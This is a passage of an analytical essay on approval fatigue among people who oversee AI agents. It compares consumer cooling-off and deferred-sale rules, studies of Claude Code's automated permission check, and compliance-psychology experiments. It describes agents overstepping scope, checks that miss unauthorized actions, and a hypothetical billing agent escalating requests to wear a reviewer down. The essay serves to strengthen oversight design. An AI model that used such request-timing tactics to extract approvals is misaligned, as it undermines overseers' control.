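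That wait exists because sellers often hold back the goods until the buyer can no longer cancel, which hurts someone who needs the goods today. Lawmakers can let buyers give up the right, but a salesman who can pressure someone into signing a contract can probably get them to sign a waiver too. Victoria's rule for repairs to accident-damaged cars addressed this by letting customers waive the three-day period only once a day had passed since they authorised the repair. A model law that the National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970 instead made an exception for buyers who asked the seller to provide something without delay in an emergency.

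The objection is weaker for overseers. A reviewer who approves write access is using the company's authority, and the customers whose records are at stake have no say. The company may still want some approvals to be final, for example so it can tell customers that their invoices are correct.

The other traditional objection is the cost to sellers. Bachman argued that honest direct sellers should not be penalised for the conduct of unscrupulous ones, and several sellers feared that competitors would use the cooling-off period to poach their customers. Senator Warren Magnuson noted the opposite argument, that reputable sellers might gain because people would buy more readily if they could get out of a bad deal.

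Experience suggests that the opponents overestimated the cost. In 1995, after a review that drew on comments from only ten organisations, the FTC voted 5–0 to keep its rule, finding that it brought substantial benefits without imposing unreasonable costs on sellers. When Sovern asked businesses what the right to cancel had cost them, more than four-fifths of those that answered said nothing or very little.

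The answers are credible because sellers have little reason to understate the cost of a regulation, but they may not be representative of all sellers. The survey covered certain types of business in certain states, and Sovern suspects that the businesses that took part were more conscientious than those that refused. A company that relied on high-pressure selling might have reported higher costs.

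Low costs can also mean that the right does little, since sellers lose almost nothing if buyers rarely cancel. The businesses in Sovern's survey indicated that few did. Buyers may instead have had less to regret because sellers stopped pressuring them, and some early reports fit this explanation. A consumer association in Maryland told the FTC that it had received no complaints about home sales since the state's cooling-off law took effect in July 1970, and a Wisconsin official said that such a law had nearly eliminated problems with freezer meat plans. But these accounts came from people who favoured the laws, and they do not establish that cancellation rights caused the improvement. Sovern doubts that sellers would change their behaviour because of a right that hardly anyone used.

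For a company that uses AI agents, the cost of a right to cancel would depend mostly on how much has to be undone. Consumer Affairs Victoria lists three drawbacks of cooling-off periods: delay, administration and moral hazard, which means taking less care because a safeguard reduces the consequences. Reviewers who know they can cancel may examine requests less closely, which would make approval fatigue worse.

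Undoing an approval also gets harder with time. A buyer can return an unopened vacuum cleaner as easily on the third day as on the first. But once the billing system has used the 340 corrected records, the company may have to withdraw invoices, refund payments and explain the mistake to customers. It could avoid this by holding the invoices until the reviewer's cancellation period ends, but then they would miss the six o'clock run.

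## The case for a wait before the decision counts

A deferral gives people time to reconsider before their decision takes effect. If the billing company used one, the agent would not receive write access until the wait was over, so a reviewer who changed their mind during the wait would have no records to restore and no invoices to withdraw. Under the strict version, opt-in confirmation, the approval would also lapse unless the reviewer confirmed it after the wait.

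A right to cancel can give someone as much time to think as opt-in confirmation does, but the default is different. Suppose a customer signs a contract on Monday, has three days to think it over, and forgets about it. The sale goes through if the customer had a right to cancel, but not if the customer had to confirm. Forgetfulness and dislike of paperwork therefore help the seller under a right to cancel and hurt the seller under opt-in confirmation.

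The idea of a wait before the decision counts is as old as the cooling-off right. The House approved three days' advance notice before Congress settled on a right to cancel in the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. Under the House version, a borrower who did nothing would have had no loan. Two years later, the National Consumer Law Center's model law, the National Consumer Act, required the buyer to affirm a purchase in writing. Cooling-off rights nevertheless became what Sovern calls a standard tool of consumer protection.

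### Two clear days for British car buyers

In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced a waiting period for sales of guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell alongside cars. After a total loss, an ordinary motor policy may pay less than the driver paid for the car, and GAP insurance can cover the difference. If the car cost £15,000 and the motor insurer pays £10,000, a GAP policy tied to the purchase price would pay the other £5,000.

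The FCA's *Guaranteed Asset Protection insurance* (2015) explains why the regulator stepped in. In the FCA's research, 59% of people who bought the insurance with a car had not thought about it until that day, and only 19% had shopped around. Claims came to only 10% of premiums. The FCA attributed much of this to selling the insurance in the showroom, where the dealer can offer it to someone already buying a car, while a rival insurer has to find that person first. The dealer has a situational monopoly like the doorstep salesman's, but a weaker one because the customer can walk out.

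The wait starts when the dealer gives the customer certain facts in writing or another lasting form. These include the price of the insurance on its own, its main exclusions, whether it is optional, and the fact that other companies sell it. The dealer must also state the date, so the customer can tell when the wait began. The dealer may not complete the sale until two clear days have passed. A customer who receives the information on Monday can therefore buy the insurance on Thursday.

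Only the customer can shorten the wait. On Tuesday the dealer may complete the sale if the customer initiates it, consents to the early sale and confirms that they understand the usual restriction. This helps separate people who want the insurance from people who would agree to it only if someone asked. US debt collection has a similar exception for calls that the debtor has requested.

Many firms wanted customers to be able to waive the wait on the spot. The FCA refused, because customers who did so would have no time to use the information, and the sale would be much the same as before. It also refused an exception for people who had bought GAP insurance previously, since they might never have compared prices. A dealer therefore cannot provide the information and sell the insurance on the same day, even if the customer is keen to buy.

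Some firms argued that customers could rely on their cancellation rights, and one reported that most GAP policies sold with cars now gave customers 30 days to cancel instead of the required 14. The FCA replied that few customers cancelled. It wanted people to compare policies before they bought one, and expected inertia to stop many from switching afterwards.

The firms also disagreed about how long the wait should be. Most of those who objected to the FCA's choice wanted a shorter wait, partly because a customer can choose, buy and collect a used car in a day. One respondent asked for ten days, arguing that customers with less time would feel too rushed to search. The FCA kept a single period for all cars because separate rules for new and used ones would be hard to explain.

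An earlier British rule, on extended warranties for electrical goods, reduced urgency without requiring a wait. From 2005, sellers had to give a written quotation to any customer who asked and keep the offer open on the same terms for 30 days. Customers could then take time to decide without losing the price, but someone tired of listening to the seller could still buy on the spot.

One respondent warned the FCA that dealers might evade the rule by selling a car only as a package with the insurance, so that customers would have to "initiate" the insurance sale to get the car. The FCA answered that the rule covers such packages. It expected firms to investigate if a dealership or an employee recorded unusually many sales begun by customers. Staff can't easily hide such a pattern across hundreds of sales, even though coaching one customer to make the first move leaves little evidence.

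The terms of the wait in the FCA's *ICOBS 6A Product specific rules* are the same as in 2015. The FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2026) proposes no changes to them while the regulator collects data on the effects of a separate 2024 intervention in the GAP market.

### Four days in Australia

On 5 October 2021, Australia began requiring a wait in sales of most add-on insurance, which covers a risk connected with something else the customer is buying, such as a loan or a phone (ASIC (2021)). A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, had found poor-value products and unfair selling.

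ASIC's *The deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2021) explains the stages of a sale to sellers. Once a customer shows an intention to buy a phone, the shop may describe and offer phone insurance but may not sell it. The wait begins when the customer has both committed to buying the phone and received information in a form that ASIC prescribes, and it lasts until the end of the fourth day after that. If both conditions are met on Sunday 1 January, the shop cannot sell the insurance until after Thursday 5 January. From six weeks after the wait began, Australia's general ban on unsolicited offers of financial products applies instead.

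The wait should start when the customer commits to the purchase, because the customer then knows what there is to insure. A British dealer can provide the information early in a long car sale, so that the wait is over before the customer signs for the car, but an Australian seller can't. Someone who buys a car with a loan makes two commitments, one when ordering the car and another when the lender confirms in writing that it has approved the loan. The wait for insurance on the loan therefore starts later than the wait for insurance on the car.

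During the four days, the seller may make offers only in writing. The Australian Treasury's *Financial Sector Reform (Hayne Royal Commission Response—Protecting Consumers (2020 Measures)) Bill 2020* (2020), which explains a draft of the law, gives the example of Frank, who phones a shop during the wait with a question about phone insurance. The shop may answer him, but it commits an offence if it then offers to sell him the policy, because he did not call about buying it. Customers can also tell a seller to stop making offers, after which even an offer by email is an offence.

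The Australian rule allows written offers during the wait, so it is weaker than a full no-contact period. People can ignore a letter more easily than a salesman in front of them, but a rule with this exception would do little against an AI agent that makes all its requests in writing. The Australian rule is still stricter than the British one in that customers cannot end the wait early, even on their own initiative.

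Under Australian law, the customer also has to act again after the four-day wait, so a customer who does nothing gets no insurance. ASIC treats insurance as sold once the customer has nothing more to do, even if the sale goes through later. A shop therefore breaks the law if it takes a customer's card details on Sunday, waits four days and then charges the card. The same applies to "free" cover that turns into a paid policy unless the customer cancels. The British rule forbids concluding the contract early but does not explicitly require the customer to act again after the wait.

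A seller might also try passing the customer to someone else. In one of ASIC's examples, a car hire company emails a customer's details to an insurer, which sells the customer a policy during the wait. Both companies commit an offence. A lender that passes on a borrower's details is still covered by the scheme even if the insurer waits three weeks to make contact, because the loan created the opportunity to sell the insurance. Rules like these block one of the closest substitutes for asking again, which is having a partner ask.

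### Harrison's second yes

The British and Australian rules postpone the sale. Paul Harrison, a lecturer at Deakin University in Australia, proposes a different rule for sales in the home in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*. The customer could sign at once, but the contract would take effect only if they contacted the company between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm the purchase.

Harrison gives several psychological reasons why people rarely undo a purchase. They value things more once they own them, prefer to leave things as they are, and want to act consistently with what they have already done. Admitting a mistake also takes mental effort. A buyer has to overcome all of these to use a right to cancel.

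Opt-in confirmation removes only some of them. The customer does not yet own the product, and doing nothing means not buying it. But the customer has signed something, perhaps after an hour of conversation, and may confirm to avoid feeling inconsistent. A rule that allowed no signature until after the wait would avoid this problem, because there would be no earlier decision to defend.

Harrison wants to bar the seller from contacting the customer before the confirmation. This ban matters more under opt-in confirmation than it would under a right to cancel. A seller whose customer can cancel has good reason to stay quiet, because the sale stands if the customer does nothing, and a phone call might remind them of their right. Under opt-in confirmation, the sale lapses unless the customer confirms it, so the seller has a strong reason to call repeatedly. Without the ban, the wait could produce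 more persistence than the original sales visit did. In Harrison's survey, some people opted in only after the seller contacted them, so sellers would probably find such calls worthwhile.

A ban on contact also makes the customer's confirmation more informative. If a customer confirms during a call from the salesman, nobody can tell whether the customer wants the product or has given in again. A customer who finds the number and calls the company at least wanted the product enough to call without being prompted at that moment. The salesman could still encourage the call during the visit, for instance by getting the customer to promise to make it or by writing the time on the calendar.

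The proposal has its own weakness, because requiring the customer to confirm within a 24-hour window creates a new deadline. A customer who is still undecided on the second evening has to choose quickly or lose the contract. The British and Australian waits put less pressure on the customer because the insurance remains on sale afterwards. A longer window would help, provided the seller still could not call while it was open.

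Harrison argues that people will confirm a purchase if the product is good and they want it badly enough. That is probably true of expensive educational software. It is less convincing for insurance, because people can need it without strongly wanting to buy it, and someone who is ill or overworked may miss the deadline to confirm.

### When people cannot wait

The most serious objection to a wait is that it can leave people without something they need. Firms told the FCA that a driver might crash before the GAP cover began, or might intend to buy it later and never do so. The FCA cited inertia as a weakness of cancellation rights, but inertia also makes people less likely to complete a purchase after they leave the showroom.

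The FCA forecast that customers without cover would lose between £90,000 and £493,000 a year, and that customers as a whole would gain between £31 million and £54 million a year, mainly from lower prices. The highest estimate of customers' losses is less than 2% of the lowest estimate of their gains. Firms would also pay a one-off cost of up to £20 million to adapt. The forecast gains depended on an assumption that a quarter of customers would shop around, which one respondent considered unjustified. The gains would also be spread over many people, while a few would bear heavy losses.

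The FCA's main answer was that nobody had to go without cover. A customer could buy GAP insurance from an independent seller immediately, or return to the dealer the next day. But a customer is covered for an accident on the way home only if there is an independent seller and the customer knows about that option, which is one reason dealers have to mention it.

Australia relies more on exemptions. The Australian Treasury's *Deferred Sales Model Class Exemptions* lists ten classes of add-on insurance that are exempt from the four-day wait. They include comprehensive and compulsory motor insurance, home and contents insurance, landlord insurance, travel insurance, and cover for transport and delivery. According to the Australian Government (2021), the exemptions are meant to manage the risk of underinsurance and give people easier access to products of high value to customers. Some buyers also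 need cover in less than four days, such as someone who wants to drive a newly bought car home or someone who books a flight abroad for the next day.

Exemptions of this kind are safer than waivers because the government decides on them in advance for a whole class of products, so a salesman cannot talk a customer into one. The government can also ask for evidence, and the Treasury has requested figures on how much of the premiums insurers pay out in claims, how often customers cancel, and how well they understand the product. The GAP insurance that the FCA studied would have been a poor candidate for exemption, because insurers paid out a small share of the premiums in claims.

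Buyers of exempt products lose the protection completely. Travel insurance may be good value on average, but a salesperson can still press it on someone whose bank card already provides it. The case for exempting it is that buying it by mistake costs little compared with an uninsured hospital bill abroad. That judgement has to be right for nearly everyone who is sold an exempt product, so exempting a broad class of products is riskier than exempting a narrow one.

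Needs and products also change, and Australia set its ten exemptions to expire on 5 October 2026. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure draft legislation* (2026), released on 27 July, would extend them to 5 October 2031. The Australian Treasury (2026) published the consultation responses on 28 September, a week before the expiry date, but its consultation page records no final decision. AFIA (2026), a trade body for finance companies, had asked in February for the exemptions to be made permanent. Permanent exemptions would spare its members some uncertainty, but they would also remove the regular occasion to check whether the products still deserve to be exempt.

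Rules can also limit a wait to certain occasions. In 2023 the FCA introduced a 24-hour wait for people investing in crypto with a firm for the first time, so existing customers could act at once. In 2024 the UK gave banks and other payment companies more time to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent. Ordinary payments go through without that delay, and the customer does not have to recognise the fraud. But the bank's staff or software must flag the payment first, and a fraudster who has coached the victim on what to tell the bank may prevent that.

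## The case for asking people less often

Some researchers and developers think people who oversee AI agents get worn down mostly by the number of requests they receive, even when no one intends to pressure them. If this approval fatigue is how oversight usually fails, rules about deadlines and repeated requests address a smaller problem. The main remedy would be to ask less often and make each request easier to judge.

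### One dangerous command per session

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions. In this mode a language model, instead of the user, checks the agent's commands and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human review.

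Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the work only as a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

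Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Adding their review to the automated check would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, with 110 commands still getting through.

The testers also got worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked 17% overall instead of 13.6%, so the length of the session does not explain most of the misses. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking yes from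 their ordinary work, in which case fewer prompts over several months might help more than fewer prompts in one afternoon.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and might have looked harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic does not report how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the test. For these reasons the exact figures may not hold outside the test, but the combined effect would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

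### Attention as a budget

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For request number *n*, the reviewer's reliability is

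r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With *C* at 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. Turan applied the model to 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, using software that scored the risk of each one and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. When the software sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions, even though some dangerous ones then skipped review.

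Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires. No people took part, and researchers who study depletion in the laboratory disagree about whether attention runs down in this way. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. Still, it shows why a count of human approvals is a poor measure of safety.

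### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

More worrying, many people have arranged not to be asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Half of the active command-line users have written rules that allow certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Asking too often can therefore leave an agent with no human check.

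Accident reports support the same conclusion. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). People don't usually post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so the collection cannot show how often automatic approval leads to accidents.

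Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they have not simply lost the ability to refuse. A plan usually comes before the work starts and explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. A permission prompt interrupts the work, often with a line of code. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command, which gives the user very little information on which to base a decision.

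But plans differ from commands in content as well as number, so the contrast cannot show that people would scrutinise commands if they saw fewer of them. A plan offers more to disagree with. A user might reject one because it leaves out a step or because they prefer another approach, and the agent can easily revise it. Most single commands are routine and give no reason to object. Even someone who never tired might reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. The figures also don't show whether the rejected plans were bad or the approved ones good.

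### An experiment with fewer prompts

A better test would show people the same actions while changing how many prompts they receive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came close with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

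One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
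|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated screening first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Screening removed nearly half of the prompts and kept all the important ones, but participants did not block more of the actions that went too far. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and usually said yes when the assistant asked. All three groups still felt highly in control.

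These results count against the idea that cutting the number of prompts is enough, but they don't refute the fatigue explanation. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and asking less often is meant to prevent fatigue after 50. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably helpful. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have wanted it to. The experiment does suggest that a rested person with few prompts still needs a reason to notice when an action goes beyond the task.

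### Requests that are easier to judge

The second half of the remedy is to improve the requests that remain. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so reading the prompt carefully would not help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may also lie outside it. A request to email a spreadsheet looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled it with customer records an hour earlier.

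Zhong and colleagues propose replacing many prompts with one review at the end. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts the changes. The user reviews a list of what the agent changed instead of a series of commands that might change something. The agent still needs permission before it reads secrets such as passwords, because reading them can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

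In the billing case, the agent could correct the 340 records in a copy of the database and show the reviewer the old and new values side by side. The reviewer would then be judging a finished repair rather than a promise about how the agent would use its access. But a reviewer who receives a list of 340 changes at half past five may skim that too. Software could shorten the list by grouping identical corrections, and could put invoices whose totals changed by an unusual amount at the top.

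### What practitioners report about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues' study of software practitioners shows how people divide their attention when nobody is testing them. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden and the rest in four other countries. The researchers interviewed them between June and August 2026 and stopped when the last interviews brought up nothing new. They then based a survey on the answers and recruited 115 respondents through professional contacts, social media and Reddit. Volunteers with strong opinions about AI agents may be overrepresented.

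Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than 48%. Anthropic's testers, though a different group, did not behave as if half of them were reading carefully.

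Their attention had not faded evenly, however. Some 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This supports the case for fewer requests, because people already give riskier requests more attention and software could do some of that sorting. But 22% refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. A company that removed prompts for everyone would take away a safeguard that some staff may be using well.

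Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some systems use past decisions to predict what a person will allow in future, which seems likely to reduce prompts. Suppose the billing reviewer has approved thirty small repairs in a row because there was no time to read them. A system that learned from this would turn approvals given out of fatigue into a standing rule and stop asking about such repairs.

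### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the damage lasts beyond a single shift and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing. The operator is then needed only when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill and an up-to-date understanding matter most.

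A reviewer who used to repair billing records by hand would know which corrections tend to cause trouble. After a year of approving an agent's repairs, the reviewer may have forgotten, and a new colleague may never have learned. Rest restores attention but not this knowledge, so asking reviewers for approval less often would not solve the whole problem.

The argument comes from a position paper that draws on other people's research. The evidence on AI agents in particular is still limited, and much of it is developers' accounts of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent.

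Their remedies go well beyond asking less:

- **Friction at chosen points.** Before a consequential approval, the reviewer might have to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption the approval rests on.
- **Breaks and rotation.** The employer enforces breaks, divides long tasks between several people, and moves staff between work with and without AI.
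- **Separate roles.** The person who approves an action should not be someone who benefits from its going ahead.
- **Planted errors.** The employer inserts known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them, and responds to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining.

Adding friction and asking people less often depend on each other, since a reviewer can write down a reasoned decision three times a day but not two hundred. Breaks, rotation and separate roles also work even if the reviewer doesn't notice being tired. In the billing case, separating the roles would mean that whoever has to get the invoices out by six does not also decide on write access. The deadline would then have less influence on the decision, and the agent could still mention the deadline.

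Mitchell and colleagues did not test the package on people who oversee agents, and they acknowledge some of its drawbacks. Measuring how attentively people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Planted errors, however, have had something close to a trial, because Anthropic's swapped prompt amounted to one planted error per tester. The results showed that planted errors can detect poor review, but not that breaks or retraining would improve it.

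### When an automated check decides

The main objection to asking people less often is that somebody or something still has to decide. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so for many users a language model now decides first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to lead the check to a bad decision. In the billing case, the phrase "so that the invoices can go out on time" would never reach the check. Auto mode also limits persistence by making the agent stop and involve the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

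The check still makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of those misses, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

Independent researchers found much higher error rates on vaguer tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checks of three products on routine operations work. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent should have deleted only the user's own. The checks approved 54% of unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.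 They also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions.

These results are compatible with the 89% success rate in the tester study, because the tasks were different. Anthropic's experimenters used commands that were clearly dangerous. Most of the bad actions in the later study were wrong only because they broke an unstated limit, and a human reviewer who didn't know the limit might have approved them too. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the share of bad actions that the checks missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. One clear instruction at the start can make many later questions unnecessary, provided someone knows enough about the work to write it.

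That condition leads to the other part of the objection, loss of skill. If the check settles nearly everything, the reviewer gets little practice, and only on the hardest cases. Supporters of automation can answer that clicking yes to 97% of prompts isn't much practice either. They can also point to experienced users of Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that these users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupt it more often. Some of them may have replaced approving each step with watching the work and stepping in.

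Mitchell and colleagues would reply that watching also requires skill, and that people need regular work without AI to keep it. They also argue that better tools alone won't solve the problem, because a clear explanation helps only someone who still has the knowledge and energy to question it. None of these studies followed overseers long enough to show whether they lose skill faster with constant prompts or with an automated check.

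The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This avoids relying on a tired person or a fallible check, but it also rules out some useful work, such as letting an agent carry out a repair to the billing database rather than only prepare it.

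Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on the automated check. The billing agent's request for write access falls into that category. With the routine requests gone, the company could require a second reviewer, a written justification or, because the decision is rare and serious, a compulsory wait. The reviewer would see the request after two or three others that day instead of forty, but would still have to decide before six o'clock.

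## Does pressure fade with time or build up with each request?

A compulsory wait protects a reviewer only if the pressure weakens during the wait. A reviewer flustered by the agent's second message will probably have calmed down by the next morning, but if the message wrongly convinced them that the repair was safe, they will probably still believe it.

Psychologists have studied these patterns for fifty years, mostly by having strangers ask each other for small favours. Newer experiments measure how long people stay persuaded after talking to an AI system. None of these studies involved a reviewer granting permissions, so any conclusion about the billing case is an inference.

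### A smaller request after a refusal

The billing agent first asked for write access to the whole database and then, after a refusal, for temporary permission to correct 340 records. Psychologists call this sequence the door-in-the-face technique. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 by asking students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of the students who heard only this request, 17% agreed. Others were first asked to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, and all refused. When the experimenter then asked them for the zoo trip, 50% agreed.

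Another group heard both favours at once and could choose either. Only 25% chose the zoo trip, so the contrast between a huge favour and a small one explains little of the gain. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel obliged to make one in return.

The finding has held up better than many from that period. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment directly in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern, according to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an account by Genschow.

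Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) tested the effect of a delay between a large request and a smaller one. They telephoned people on behalf of a road safety organisation and asked them to hand out 15 brochures to friends. When this was the only request, 62% agreed. Nearly 90% agreed if they had just refused to stand on a pavement counting cars for two hours. When the caller waited 7 to 10 days after that refusal, 50% agreed, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 62%.

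Later reviews support the result. James Dillard and colleagues (1984) combined earlier experiments and found that the technique weakens as the gap between the requests grows. Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) found no gain when more than a day separated the requests.

This supports imposing a wait, because the British and Australian waits for insurance last longer than a day. It also suggests why the wait would work. Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge (1997) argued that people feel guilty after refusing a good cause, that agreeing to a smaller request relieves the guilt, and that the guilt fades by itself if no smaller request follows. As this explanation predicts, the technique works less well for businesses than for charities. A reviewer may feel little guilt towards a piece of software, but could feel some towards the colleagues who need the invoices out by six.

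### A small yes that outlasts the wait

Cann and colleagues also tested the opposite order, known as the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people agreed to a small request before hearing the larger one. With this order, the increase in compliance lasted through the delay. A common explanation is that people who have agreed once come to see themselves as helpful or want to act consistently with what they did before, either of which could last a week.

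A pause between a small request and a larger one may even help the person asking. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) followed a granted small request with a larger one, either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. People agreed more often than a control group in every combination except an immediate second request from the same person. Two requests in a row from one person make it obvious that the demands are growing.

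Dariusz Dolinski (2011) compared the two situations in one experiment with 400 students. A visitor to their dormitories asked them to help a blind student by either filling in a long questionnaire or reading five pages of a textbook aloud for a recording. About 49% agreed to the first request. The visitor then made the other request, which was about equally demanding, either immediately or two to three days later.

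| Answer to the first request | Agreed to the second at once | Agreed to the second after 2–3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% (59 of 98) | 76% (74 of 97) |
| No | 58% (59 of 102) | 39% (40 of 103) |

The same delay made people who had refused less likely to agree to the next request, and people who had agreed more likely to. Someone exploiting this would ask again immediately after a refusal but wait a few days after an agreement. A compulsory wait blocks only the immediate request after a refusal.

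In the billing case, the agent could first ask to correct a single customer's address. The reviewer easily approves this, and two days later the agent asks for write access to the whole table. A wait before the second approval takes effect would do little to reduce the influence of the first. Software that showed the two requests together might protect the reviewer better, by making the escalation as obvious as it was to people who heard both requests from the same person in a row.

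The result also supports the earlier worry that, under Harrison's opt-in confirmation, customers may confirm a purchase to stay consistent with their first yes. But these experiments tested requests for new favours, not requests to confirm an old one, so they can't show how large the effect would be.

### A second request of the same size

The studies so far changed the size of the request. Cialdini and colleagues also tested whether persistence alone would work. They asked 24 students to take the young offenders to a museum and then, whatever the answer, made nearly the same request for a trip to the zoo. Eight agreed to the museum trip, and seven of these also agreed to the zoo. Of the 16 who had refused the museum trip, only one agreed to the zoo. Overall, a third agreed to the zoo trip, the same share as among students who had heard no other request.

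Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, found a very different figure. They had 19 Stanford students each approach 15 strangers on campus, ask them to fill in a one-page questionnaire, and then ask them to post a letter. On average, 33% agreed to the questionnaire. Of those who refused it, 43% agreed to post the letter. The students had expected only 18% of the refusers to agree.

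The experiment shows that a refusal predicts the next answer much less well than the person asking expects. If a third of people agree the first time and 43% of the rest agree the second time, about 62% agree to one of the two requests. The experiment doesn't show that a refusal makes people more willing, because nobody on campus was asked only about the letter. A separate panel had rated the two favours as about equally large, but the post office was at most 50 yards out of the strangers' way, so perhaps 43% or more would have agreed if the students had started with the letter.

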